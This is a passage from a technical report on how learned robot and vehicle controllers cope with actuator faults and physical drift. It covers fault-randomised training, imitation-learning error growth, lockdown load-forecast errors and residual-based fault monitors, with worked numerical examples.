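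dy/dt = 3y − 5λ·y

With healthy actuators, the tilt shrinks at a rate of 2 per second. At λ = 0.7, the rate is 0.5 per second, and below λ = 0.6 the tilt grows until the machine falls.

An offset instead makes the carriage stop away from its target. If a fault adds 10 cm/s to the carriage's speed, the carriage stops 2 cm from the target, where the controller's command exactly cancels the added speed. Engineers therefore often add a term to the controller that accumulates the error over time. The accumulated sum keeps changing, and the command changes with it, until the carriage is on target.

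### How accumulated error makes a large fault worse

The accumulated sum of errors becomes dangerous when the actuator reaches its limit. A larger command then has no effect, so the error persists and the sum keeps growing. Control engineers call this integrator windup.

Take a cruise control that computes its command, in m/s², from the speed deficit e and the accumulated deficit S:

u = 0.5·e + 0.1·S

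The engine normally delivers up to 2 m/s², and climbing a certain hill takes 1 m/s². On a long climb, S settles at 10, which produces the required 1 m/s². When the road levels out, the car briefly exceeds its set speed by about 1.4 m/s, ignoring air resistance.

Now suppose the engine has lost half its power. At full throttle it delivers 1 m/s², just enough to hold the car's speed on the hill. If the car spends 20 s on the hill at 3 m/s below its set speed, S grows from zero to 60. After the hill, the car returns to its set speed in 3 s, but by then S is 64.5 and the controller is still commanding 6.45 m/s². The engine therefore stays at full throttle until the car is well past its set speed. It keeps gaining speed for almost eight seconds after passing that speed and peaks about 7.1 m/s above it.

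The usual protection is to stop adding to the sum S whenever the command reaches its limit. In this example, the command is above the weakened engine's limit from the start, so S would stay at zero. This works only if the software uses the actuator's actual limit. If a valve sticks half open, the command may stay below the software's limit for a long time while S grows. A sensor on the actuator, such as one that reports the valve's position, avoids this problem.

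### Why learned models are vulnerable

An engineer can design a controller to correct for accumulated error. A learned policy acquires a similar correction only if its training encourages it, and in data from healthy machines every command has its usual effect. A policy that receives only the latest image as input will give the same command for the same image, even if that command has just failed repeatedly. Adding earlier commands to its inputs may not help. In healthy data, the knee always bends when commanded to, so the policy may learn to treat the command as evidence that the knee has bent.

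Action chunks make the policy more vulnerable because it chooses many steps in advance. In the earlier example, the gripper's predicted position was 13 cm, but at λ = 0.7 the gripper reaches only 12.1 cm, so the next chunk starts from the wrong position.

A learned model of the plant makes the same kind of error. A model trained on healthy brakes predicts that the car will stop in 33.3 m. At 70% braking, the car needs 47.6 m, so a planner that relies on this model will brake too late.

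An actuator fault can also spoil the measurements. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, point out that a four-legged robot without its hind legs may drag its body along the ground. Conventional speed estimators assume a normal pattern of foot contacts, so they can then become much less accurate. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, explain that losing a rotor makes a drone spin, which blurs camera images and distorts lidar scans.

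### Training across randomised faults

The most direct remedy is to include faults in the training. Engineers do this in simulation, where a fall costs nothing. Gravina and colleagues trained a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot with 12 joints, as follows:

1. The simulator runs 8,192 copies of the robot on stepped terrain, in episodes of up to 20 s.
2. In each episode, it picks a random joint and a random moment. From then on, that joint delivers only a fraction of its commanded torque.
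3. The fraction starts at 25%. Each time the robot follows its speed commands well enough without falling, the simulator lowers the fraction for that joint by 1.25 percentage points, until the joint has no power at all.
4. The policy earns reward for following speed commands and loses reward for collisions and wasted energy. The reward for a regular gait ignores the faulty leg, so the policy is free to find its own use for it.

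Raising the severity gradually matters because a complete motor failure at the start would leave the policy with few successful episodes to learn from.

Randomised training reduces accuracy if the policy can't detect which fault is present. Suppose a motor should deliver a force of 1, and λ is either 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The right command is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. If the policy must use the same command in both cases, 1.2 minimises the average squared error in the delivered force. The motor then delivers 20% too much force when healthy and 40% too little when faulty.

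Zhou, Cao and colleagues likewise argue in *MAVEN* (2026) that randomisation produces a cautious drone policy that performs worse on every individual drone than a policy specialised for that drone.

### Inferring the fault from commands and responses

A policy can avoid this compromise if it knows the state of its actuators. Most machines do not measure λ directly, but they can infer it by comparing recent commands with their effects. If a command of 2 delivers 1.5 and a command of 4 delivers 2.5, then λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5. With only one of these commands, many combinations of λ and b would fit.

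The comparison can't detect a fault in an actuator that the machine isn't using. It misses weak brakes while a car cruises on an open motorway, and light braking at 2 m/s² won't show that the brakes are limited to 4 m/s². An emergency stop may be the first command large enough to expose the fault.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, train a neural network to make the comparison for every joint of a robot:

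1. At the start of a simulated episode, the simulator assigns each joint a health value between 0 and 1, which is its λ.
2. The robot carries out each command multiplied by these values.
3. An estimator network receives the last ten observations and commands and predicts the health of every joint. Because the simulator knows the true values, training can reduce the squared error of the prediction directly.
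4. The policy receives the predicted values along with its usual inputs, and learns to shift work from weak joints to strong ones.
5. On a real robot the true values would be unknown, so the policy would rely on the predictions alone.

Both networks stay fixed during operation, unlike in online learning. Only the estimate changes.

To find out what the estimate adds, Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy on the same faults without it. The table gives the return (the total reward in an episode) for the two walking robots and the share of successful attempts for the robot arm.

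| Simulated task | Trained without faults | Trained with random faults | Random faults and health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm stacks cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm opens a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Arm picks up an object | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

Random faults alone helped surprisingly little, and they didn't help at all in stacking. The policy also benefited from information about which joints were weak. When it received only a single number for the health of the whole robot, it achieved only 82% of the full system's performance.

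For the arm, however, the full system beat the policy without fault training in only 82% of the fault conditions. The simulated faults were also simpler than real ones. In Go2 and Cassie, the health value scales how far the joint's target moves from its default angle, not the motor's torque. A joint with a health of 0 therefore holds its default angle at full strength, so it is more like a locked joint than one without power.

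Gravina and colleagues train part of a robot's policy to estimate an internal summary of the fault instead of a health value. A second network, used only in training, computes the target summary from the true fault. The robot's inputs include the gap between each joint's commanded and measured angle, so a limp joint shows up quickly. Adding one earlier observation to the latest one gave most of the benefit, and longer histories added little.

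Turrisi and colleagues instead use the estimate to choose which policy to run. One network classifies the fault, and the system then runs a specialist policy for that fault. In simulation, specialists with layers of 32 units performed about as well as a single general policy with layers of 128. But each specialist learns only from episodes with its own fault. Training for four conditions took more than 16,000 parallel simulations, and each additional fault would require more. If the network misclassified the fault, the system would also run the wrong specialist.

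A monitor that uses any of these estimators has to distinguish a weaker motor from a heavier load, because both make the same command produce less movement.

### Recovery in tests

Zhang and colleagues trace the learning of compensatory movements to *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) by Cully, Clune and colleagues, whose damaged robots recovered by discovering new ways to move. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), later work on walking robots covered more joints, severities and types of failure. Most of the recent tests below still cover only one kind of fault.

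| Work | Machine and fault | Result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravina and colleagues | 68 kg four-legged robot, one knee without power | Keeps walking | Yes, on flat ground |
| Turrisi and colleagues | Go2, one or both hind legs off | Crosses rocks on three legs; moves on flat ground with two | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Small drone, one motor loses 30% of its thrust | 95% success, against 53% for an ordinary controller | No |
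| Zhou, Cao and colleagues | Drone, one rotor loses up to 70% of its thrust | Flies fast through a series of waypoints | Yes |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues | Drone, one rotor fails completely | 90 to 100% success in simulation; also flies in cluttered rooms and forests | Yes |

The experiments on walking robots show that policies trained in simulation can work on real machines, but they don't show how reliably, because neither Gravina and colleagues nor Turrisi and colleagues give a success rate on hardware. Both teams deliberately switched off the motors, which produces a cleaner fault than when a motor overheats and cuts in and out.

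Kyon also walked without the terrain map that its policy had in simulation. In simulation, it climbed stairs after losing power in a hip joint and crossed ramps of up to 13° after a knee failed. Knee failures were generally the hardest and often led to a three-legged gait, whereas a leg with a failed hip joint could still help with balance. Gravina and colleagues argue that heavy robots can't copy the quick corrective steps of small ones because their motors have less force to spare. They therefore let the policy change its stepping frequency. After a knee failure, the robot stepped faster while one leg supported it and slower while two did.

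A robot with a weak leg may keep walking but still fail at its task. *FT-WBC* points out that a robot with an arm on its back adjusts its posture to extend the arm's reach, so a weak leg can also limit what the arm can do.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest success rates among the drone studies. Its policy uses the past second of movements and commands to add a correction of up to 20% to the commands of an ordinary PID controller. The researchers slowed one motor by 10 to 20%. Because thrust grows with the square of speed, a 20% loss of speed reduces that motor's thrust by 36%. The correction raised the success rate from 53% to 95%, and the rate was still 91% on a larger drone not used in training.

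To succeed, though, the drone only had to stay within 17 cm of its target for one second. In one example, the drone with only the ordinary controller crashed after about seven seconds, so a longer test might well have shown a larger difference between the methods.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues address a harder fault, using conventional equations rather than a learned policy. When a motor stops, its measured speed drops, and their system detects this in 0.028 s. When a propeller flies off, the motor keeps turning, so the system must infer the missing thrust from the drone's motion, which takes 0.184 s. The drone then needs almost 3 s to steady itself. The success rates were 100% for stopped motors and 90% for lost propellers, but each group had only 20 simulated flights, so the difference is two flights.

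### What no policy can recover

Even a policy given an exact description of the fault can produce the required forces F only if some commands u within the remaining actuators' limits satisfy Λ·u + b = F. If no such commands exist, more training won't help.

Whether the braking car can avoid the collision depends on when it detects the fault. If the strongest possible command is 6 m/s² and λ is 0.7, no command at 45 m can prevent the collision. With the same brakes, the car would stop in time if it began responding at 52 m.

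A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needs to control four things: its total thrust, its tilt in two directions, and its heading. The rotors sit at the corners of a square, and neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions. Number them 1 to 4 around the square, with thrusts u₁ to u₄. To hover level with a steady heading, the drone has to satisfy four equations:

- Weight: u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ = mg
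- Tilt in one direction: u₁ + u₂ = u₃ + u₄
- Tilt in the other: u₂ + u₃ = u₁ + u₄
- Heading: u₁ + u₃ = u₂ + u₄

With four working rotors, each carries a quarter of the weight. If rotor 1 fails, u₁ = 0, and u₃ must also be zero to satisfy the two tilt equations. Rotors 2 and 4 then carry half the weight each. They spin in the same direction, so nothing balances their torque and the heading equation cannot be satisfied. The drone spins faster until air resistance stops the acceleration. In the simulations by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, it reached 11 radians per second, or almost two turns a second. They added four plates to their real drone's landing gear to slow the spin, so that the lidar could still map the surroundings.

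A four-rotor drone that loses a rotor can still control its position if it gives up control of its heading. In a simulation in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026), a 3 kg drone loses a rotor in mid-flight and stays on its path while it turns. This works only if two rotors can lift the drone, so all four together must be able to lift at least twice its weight. The small drone that Kim and colleagues simulated can lift 2.25 times its weight. Their larger one can lift exactly twice its weight, so after losing a rotor it could hover level at full thrust but would have no thrust left for climbing or stopping a fall.

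The same limit restricts manoeuvres. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that can lift 2.25 times its weight can accelerate sideways at about 2 g without losing height. On two rotors, it can reach only about 0.5 g. The drone may then hit a tree on a flight path that was safe before the failure, so Zhou, Wang and colleagues lower the acceleration limit in their path planner as soon as they detect the fault. Losing two rotors is even harder to handle, and *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves it to future work.

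## How does a physical process drift away from the training data?

A learned model can also fail when no part of the machine is broken, because the process it controls no longer matches its training data. For example, a car that learned to brake on dry roads can hit an obstacle on a wet one, even though its brakes work and its distance estimate is right.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

Let X be the inputs of a model and Y the correct output. The training data are samples from the joint distribution of X and Y, which has two factors:

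P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, P(X), with no change in the correct output for a given input, P(Y|X). Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, but call covariate shift "data drift".

Covariate shift can cause errors even though the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same, because a model learns that relation only where it has data. Suppose a model fits a straight line to the stopping distances of cars travelling at 18 to 22 m/s. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car travelling at speed v stops in v²/12 metres. A line that touches this curve at 20 m/s is wrong by at most 0.33 m between 18 and 22 m/s. At 30 m/s, it predicts 66.7 m, but the car needs 75 m.

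The average error can also rise without any new kind of input if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% on daytime images and 10% on night images. If 5% of the images are taken at night, its overall error rate is 1.45%. If half are taken at night, as may happen in winter, the rate is 5.5%.

With concept drift, the model is wrong even on inputs it has processed many times. The drift is harder to notice because those inputs can look normal. Detecting it requires the correct outputs, which Naveed and colleagues point out are often unavailable while a system is running.

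### Why the same input can require a different output

On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car in the braking example hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s, even if every distance estimate is right. To stop in time, it would have to give the brake command 54 m from the obstacle instead of 45 m.

On dry and wet roads, the controller receives the same input, 45 m at 20 m/s, but the right command differs. The difference comes from a variable z that the controller doesn't receive, in this case the state of the road:

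P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X,z) · P(z|X)

The physics of braking, P(Y|X,z), stays the same. But when the road is wet more often, P(z|X) changes, and P(Y|X) changes with it.

For example, Y could be the stopping distance from 20 m/s, which is 33.3 m on a dry road and 50 m on a wet one. If 10% of the stops in the training data were on wet roads, a model that minimises the squared error predicts the average, 35 m. In a rainy month with 60% wet roads, the average rises to 43.3 m, but the model still predicts 35 m. More recordings without z (here, whether the road is wet) would at best correct the average, which would still be too short for every wet stop.

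Another solution is to measure z. If the model also receives the state of the road, a wet road is a rarer input, and the concept drift becomes covariate shift. Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends on the machine's sensors as well as on the plant.

### Physical causes and how fast they act

Drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring, and one cause can combine several of these.

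| Cause | What changes | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Wear of a pump | The same command moves less liquid | Gradual, over months or years |
| Fouling (deposits) in a heat exchanger | The same flow of coolant removes less heat | Gradual, then a sudden reversal after cleaning |
| Battery | The motors deliver less force as it discharges | Recurring with every charge, and gradual as the battery ages |
| New payload | The same force produces less acceleration | Sudden |
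| Seasons | Light, temperature and grip | Recurring |
| New raw material | A reactor responds differently to the same heat | Sudden, with each delivery |
| Maintenance or a software update | Camera angle or controller settings | Sudden |
| Human behaviour | People drive or use electricity at different times | Sudden or gradual |

Bulusu describes analyses of drone crashes in which a new payload changed the drone's inertia, but the firmware kept its old controller settings and the drone became unstable. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large models that run on robots, adds that vibration and wear shift a robot's calibration and that temperature changes its sensor noise. When a sensor drifts, the model's inputs change even if the physical process has stayed the same.

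Copying a policy to a second robot can have the same effect as a sudden drift. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists camera placement, fingertip wear, controller settings and firmware among the differences between robots of the same model. Each robot therefore needs its own calibration values.

Whether a drift is dangerous depends on its speed compared with how often someone can check for it:

largest unnoticed change = rate of change × time between checks

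The car can lose almost 19% of its braking force and still stop before the obstacle. Wear that removes 0.1% of the original force a day would take about six months to reach that limit, and any hard stop in that time would reveal the loss. A rain shower can remove a third of the available braking in minutes, perhaps before the car next has to brake hard.

### How a policy changes its own inputs

A policy in a control loop affects its own future inputs, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. The distribution of inputs, P_π(X), thus depends on the policy π. The training data usually come from an expert, such as a human driver, with a different policy π*. Once the learned policy takes over, the inputs come from P_π(X) instead of P_π*(X), even if neither the plant nor its surroundings have changed. This is how the steering model at the start of the report ended up in positions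 that careful drivers rarely reach.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how fast the resulting errors can accumulate. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encountered. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it into a situation that the recordings don't cover, and all later actions are wrong too. A first mistake at step t of a task with T steps then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes. Since the probability of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε, the expected total is at most:

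ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell's bound, T²ε, is slightly looser but also grows with the square of T. The table shows the expected number of mistakes for ε = 0.1% and ten commands a second.

| Length of task | Steps | Mistakes have no after-effects (Tε) | All actions after the first mistake are wrong | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
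| 10 s | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 60 s | 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |

In the worst case, the policy makes about 30 times as many mistakes on a task that lasts six times as long. Its accuracy on an ordinary test set would be 99.9% for all three tasks.

Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). But the paper also proves a smaller bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake within five steps, u is at most 5, and the bound for the 60-second task falls from 360 mistakes to 3.

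The smaller bound has a second condition that is easy to overlook. The error rate ε must now apply to the situations that the policy itself reaches, which the expert's recordings don't show. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm called DAgger:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy control the machine and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
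4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new policy, and repeat from step 2.

Under idealised assumptions, including unlimited data in each round, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, one of them a racing game. With a real car, step 2 would mean letting a partly trained policy drive.

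### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's bound treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between "brake" and "don't brake". It is useless for a continuous action such as a steering angle, because a learned policy almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. Nearly every action then counts as wrong, and ε is close to 1. A useful bound for steering needs to account for the size of each error.

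Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially, even in a plant that seems easy to control. They construct a family of control problems in which a model can imitate the expert's recorded actions with an error of about εₙ after n demonstrations. For any learning method of the type they consider, at least one problem in the family then has an error in operation of at least:

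C · min(1.05^H · εₙ, 1/(ML²))

H is the number of steps, C is a constant, and L and M limit how abruptly the policy's output may change with its input. The factor 1.05^H doubles every 14 steps, reaching 132 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200 steps, or 4 s at 50 commands a second. The second term caps the growth.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The plant is stable by itself, so the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially. The same holds when the expert controls it.
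- The plant and the expert are smooth and contain no randomness.
- The learner has only the expert's recordings. It doesn't know the equations of the plant and cannot experiment with it.
- The learned policy is smooth and uses only the current state. If it adds random noise, the noise doesn't depend on the state.

A simplified example shows how a stable plant can still lead to growing errors. A spring pulls a trolley towards its target, so that its distance x from the target shrinks by 10% in each step. A motor adds b·u, where u is the command and b is either 1 or −1, depending on the wiring:

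new x = 0.9x + b·u

An expert who knows the wiring chooses u = −0.2x if b = 1, or u = 0.2x if b = −1. Either way, the distance shrinks to 0.7x. But if every demonstration starts exactly on target, the recordings contain only x = 0 and u = 0, which fit either wiring. A model that learns the wrong rule turns 0.9x into 1.1x, so an initial error of 1 mm grows to 117 mm in 50 steps.

In this example, the model could stay safe by always choosing u = 0 and letting the spring act alone. Simchowitz and colleagues design their problems so that doing nothing differs clearly from the demonstrations. A model that imitates the expert well therefore risks making one of the possible plants unstable. When they simulated one such plant, doing nothing produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than all the learned policies.

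More demonstrations help little. In the theorem, εₙ = n^(−s/k), where n is the number of demonstrations, s describes how smooth the expert's policy is, and k is the number of dimensions that make it hard to learn. If s/k is 1/2, offsetting the factor of 132 after 100 steps takes 132², or about 17,000, times as many demonstrations.

The theorem proves that such plants exist, not that they are common, and the rate of 5% per step applies only to the constructed family. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for plants that may be unstable by themselves, like drones and walking robots. For these plants, no method that learns only from expert recordings can rule out exponential growth in the worst case. This result doesn't apply to the successful robots in the previous section, which learned by trial and error in simulation.

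### Chunks and noise as remedies

It is also possible to get around the theorem by changing the conditions it assumes. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out, because the recordings then show how the expert corrects deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practical remedies.

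The first is the action chunk, which the report has so far treated as a way to hide latency. While a robot carries out a chunk, a flawed policy cannot respond to its own errors, and a stable plant has time to reduce them. Suppose the trolley's model has the wrong rule but plans l actions from one measurement. Its plan assumes that x shrinks to 0.7x in each step, so its commands shrink at the same rate. After the whole chunk, the distance is:

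new x = (2 · 0.9^l − 0.7^l) · x

| Actions in each chunk | Distance is multiplied by | 1 mm becomes, after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 304 mm |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.2 mm |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.6 mm |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.1 mm |

The model is equally wrong about the wiring in every row. Zhang and colleagues prove that for stable plants and sufficiently long chunks of actions, the total error no longer grows with task length beyond the error on the demonstrations. The robot has to carry out the chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first doesn't help.

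Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast conventional controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy outputs. In a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse. Long chunks also delay the response to anything new, so chunk length involves a trade-off between two safety concerns.

The second remedy, noise injection, also works for unstable plants. While the expert demonstrates the task, the engineers add random disturbances to the actions the machine carries out, but record the actions the expert intended. In the trolley example, the disturbances push the trolley off target, and the expert's corrections reveal the wiring. Zhang and colleagues prove that when half of the demonstrations are disturbed, the squared error in operation grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. The result requires a smooth plant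 and an expert who can stabilise it.

In simulated running robots, noise injection did about as well as DAgger without ever letting a half-trained policy control the robot. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones made the method fail badly. Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation, and they caution that simple random noise may not suit very dexterous robots.

Both remedies assume that the plant stays as it was during the demonstrations. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* warns that model error and physical drift can reinforce each other. For example, a worn joint moves a robot into positions that are rarer in its training data. The policy makes larger errors there, which move the robot even further from that data.

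### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

France's lockdown in March 2020 is a clearly measured example of sudden concept drift. Electricity producers have to match demand, so they plan their output from forecasts. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the type of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, uses as its main forecasting tool. Its inputs include the temperature, the day of the week, the time of year, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

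| Period | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 1.39% | 1,085 MW |
| 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 4.83% | 2,961 MW |
| 16 April to 7 June 2020 | 3.12% | 1,753 MW |

On the first two days, the typical error was 3,005 MW. The calendar and the weather were ordinary, but fewer people went out to work, and this change was not measured. Working-day demand now resembled Saturday demand. The model kept predicting too much demand even though it received the previous day's figures. It had learned, for example, that demand rises sharply from Sunday to Monday, and this rise largely disappeared in the lockdown.

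One remedy was to measure the missing variable indirectly, using data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Obst and colleagues adjusted the French model by the changes they found in the Italian data, which cut the typical error on the first two days to 1,984 MW. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and in the second period the adjusted model's average error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the original. Models that kept learning from new French data did better. The best of them had an average error of about 2.7% in the first month, still about twice the normal level.

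The study measured only predictions. Experts had to correct the forecasts by hand, and Obst and colleagues describe the poor forecasts as costly and a threat to the proper functioning of the grid, but they don't report any failure of supply. The drift took only a day or two, but demand data arrive every half hour, so forecasters could see the error almost at once. They had difficulty finding a better forecast because the model's training data included no lockdown. The study also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so real errors would have been somewhat larger in all three periods.

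### Learned estimators in process plants

Chemical plants often cannot measure a product's quality or concentration continuously, so they use a learned model, called a soft sensor, to estimate it from temperatures, flows and pressures. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that new samples, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days. In the meantime, a biased estimate can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

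Suppose a laboratory takes a sample every eight hours and needs four hours to analyse it. If the estimated concentration starts to drift from the true value by 0.2 percentage points an hour just after a sample, the next result arrives 12 hours later, when the error has reached 2.4 points. After a sudden change of raw material, the full error can last 12 hours. If a controller uses the estimate to hold a set value, the display will look normal throughout, as with the faulty reactor thermometer.

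Zong and colleagues distinguish five causes of error: a constant offset in the measurements, a wrong scale, an unmeasured change in the material entering the plant, a faster or slower process response, and a change in the relation between the model's internal state and the correct output. These causes require different corrections, but the first laboratory result shows only that the estimate is wrong.

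Their method uses evidence that is available sooner. At the start of each operating period, a large language model processes the shift logs and maintenance records and identifies which of the five causes are likely. The software combines the language model's output with sensor data and any laboratory results, then adds a limited correction to the soft sensor's estimate. If the evidence is weak or contradictory, the software returns to the original estimate. The language model runs only once per period, so it doesn't slow down individual predictions.

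Zong and colleagues tested the method on a process that thickens mineral slurry and on a public dataset on penicillin production. The average error fell by more than 20% in settings with major changes, a useful reduction that can still leave most of the error in place. This test, too, covered only prediction, and they leave longer tests in closed-loop production to future work. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests that some plants could also retrain their models daily or weekly to handle slow drift.

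### Robots over minutes and months

Drift directly affects how well a robot is controlled. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) reports tests in which researchers changed a robot's hardware after training, for example by adding a constant bias to its movements. The original vision-language-action model did drastically worse, and further training on data from the changed robot still left it weak on most tasks. A version that also received a record of its own failed attempt could compensate for a biased arm on the next attempt. Failing once is acceptable when the task is to put a cap on a marker, but a car that fails may not get a second attempt.

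Gradual drift rarely shows up in such tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey with the same main title as the earlier one, notes that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, while robots at work must run for days. It also mentions longer trials, including 13 hours of continuous espresso preparation and a project with a combined 104 days of autonomous operation. These figures don't show how much drift the robots encountered.

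*From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes gradual drift on real hardware. A commercial humanoid robot performed a 9.7-minute dance and finished about 1.5 m behind its starting point, an average drift of 15 cm a minute. Some of the drift came from brief losses of balance, each of which left the robot a few centimetres further back after it recovered. The policy also steered by the robot's estimate of its position, so when that estimate drifted, the robot did too.

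An observer could see the displacement within minutes. The robot could not detect the second part of the displacement from its position estimate, because the estimate showed the robot in the right place. A camera fixed to the stage would have provided the missing measurement.

The same policy had drifted less in trials three months earlier. The researchers think the calibration of the robot's joints and motion sensors had probably changed since then, but they haven't isolated the cause. If they are right, the change went unnoticed until they repeated a long performance and compared the results, because a test of a few seconds would have shown a displacement of only about a centimetre.

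A soft floor caused a much faster failure. Every version of the policy consistently failed on foam, which gives way under the feet and changes how the robot responds to the same command. The researchers suggest varying the softness of the simulated floor during training, but they haven't tried it yet.

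## How can a monitor detect a fault or drift, and tell which it is?

The dancing humanoid had no second measurement to compare its position estimate with. Every runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during operation and raises an alarm, needs such a comparison. Timing monitors compare timestamps with a clock. Most monitors that detect wrong measurements, weak actuators and drift compare measurements with predictions.

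### The residual

The residual is the difference between a measurement y and the value ŷ that a model predicted for it:

rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ

The prediction can come from another sensor, the equations of the plant or a learned model. In the earlier example, the lidar and the camera system have typical errors of 0.5 m and 2 m. If the camera's distance is used to predict the lidar's, the residual varies around zero with a standard deviation σ of √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 m. A residual of 1 m is then normal, while one of 9 m suggests a fault.

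To make residuals from different sensors comparable, engineers divide by σ and square the result:

- one measurement: z = r²/σ²
- several measurements: z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

The matrix Σ describes how much each residual normally varies and how the residuals vary together. If the noise is normally distributed and nothing is wrong, z follows a chi-square distribution (Murguia and Ruths, 2017, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*). Its average equals the number of measurements. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and looks up the matching threshold in a table. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses the same procedure. For a rate of 0.1% per check, the threshold is 10.8 for one measurement, 13.8 for two and 16.3 for three.

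If the lidar reads 25% too high, it reads 45 m when the obstacle is 36 m away. The residual is then about 9 m, so z is 19 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the lidar reads only 10% too high, the residual at a reading of 45 m is about 4.1 m and z is 3.9, well below the threshold.

Many monitors predict the next measurement with a Kalman filter, which applies the plant's equations to its last state estimate and the latest command. When the measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. This correction can hide a fault. Suppose the lidar is the only distance sensor and suddenly begins to read 8 m too high. The residual (the measurement minus the prediction) jumps to 8 m, but the estimate then moves towards the false distance step by step, so the residual fades while the sensor error remains. The monitor has only the first few checks to catch the fault.

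### Adding up small deviations

The chi-square test treats each check separately, so it wastes the evidence from a small deviation that persists. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) collects that evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

Here r is the residual in standard deviations, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold h. Without a fault, r averages zero, so subtracting k tends to lower S. S cannot fall below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't delay a later alarm. If a fault shifts r by one standard deviation and k is 0.5, S rises by an average of 0.5 per check and reaches 5 after about ten checks. A second sum using −r detects shifts in the other direction. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, setting k to half the shift gives the shortest delay for a given time between false alarms.

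The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth measurement on, the mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum changes as follows.

| Measurement | Value | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
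| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at measurement 12, although no value leaves the conventional limits of three standard deviations (35 to 65). Averaging all values since the sum was last zero gives an estimate of the new mean, 55.2. Six of those eleven values came before the change, so the estimate is too low. For the same reason, the time of the last zero can be a poor estimate of when a fault began.

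The chapter also lists how many checks the test needs on average. For a monitor that runs ten times a second, these figures become:

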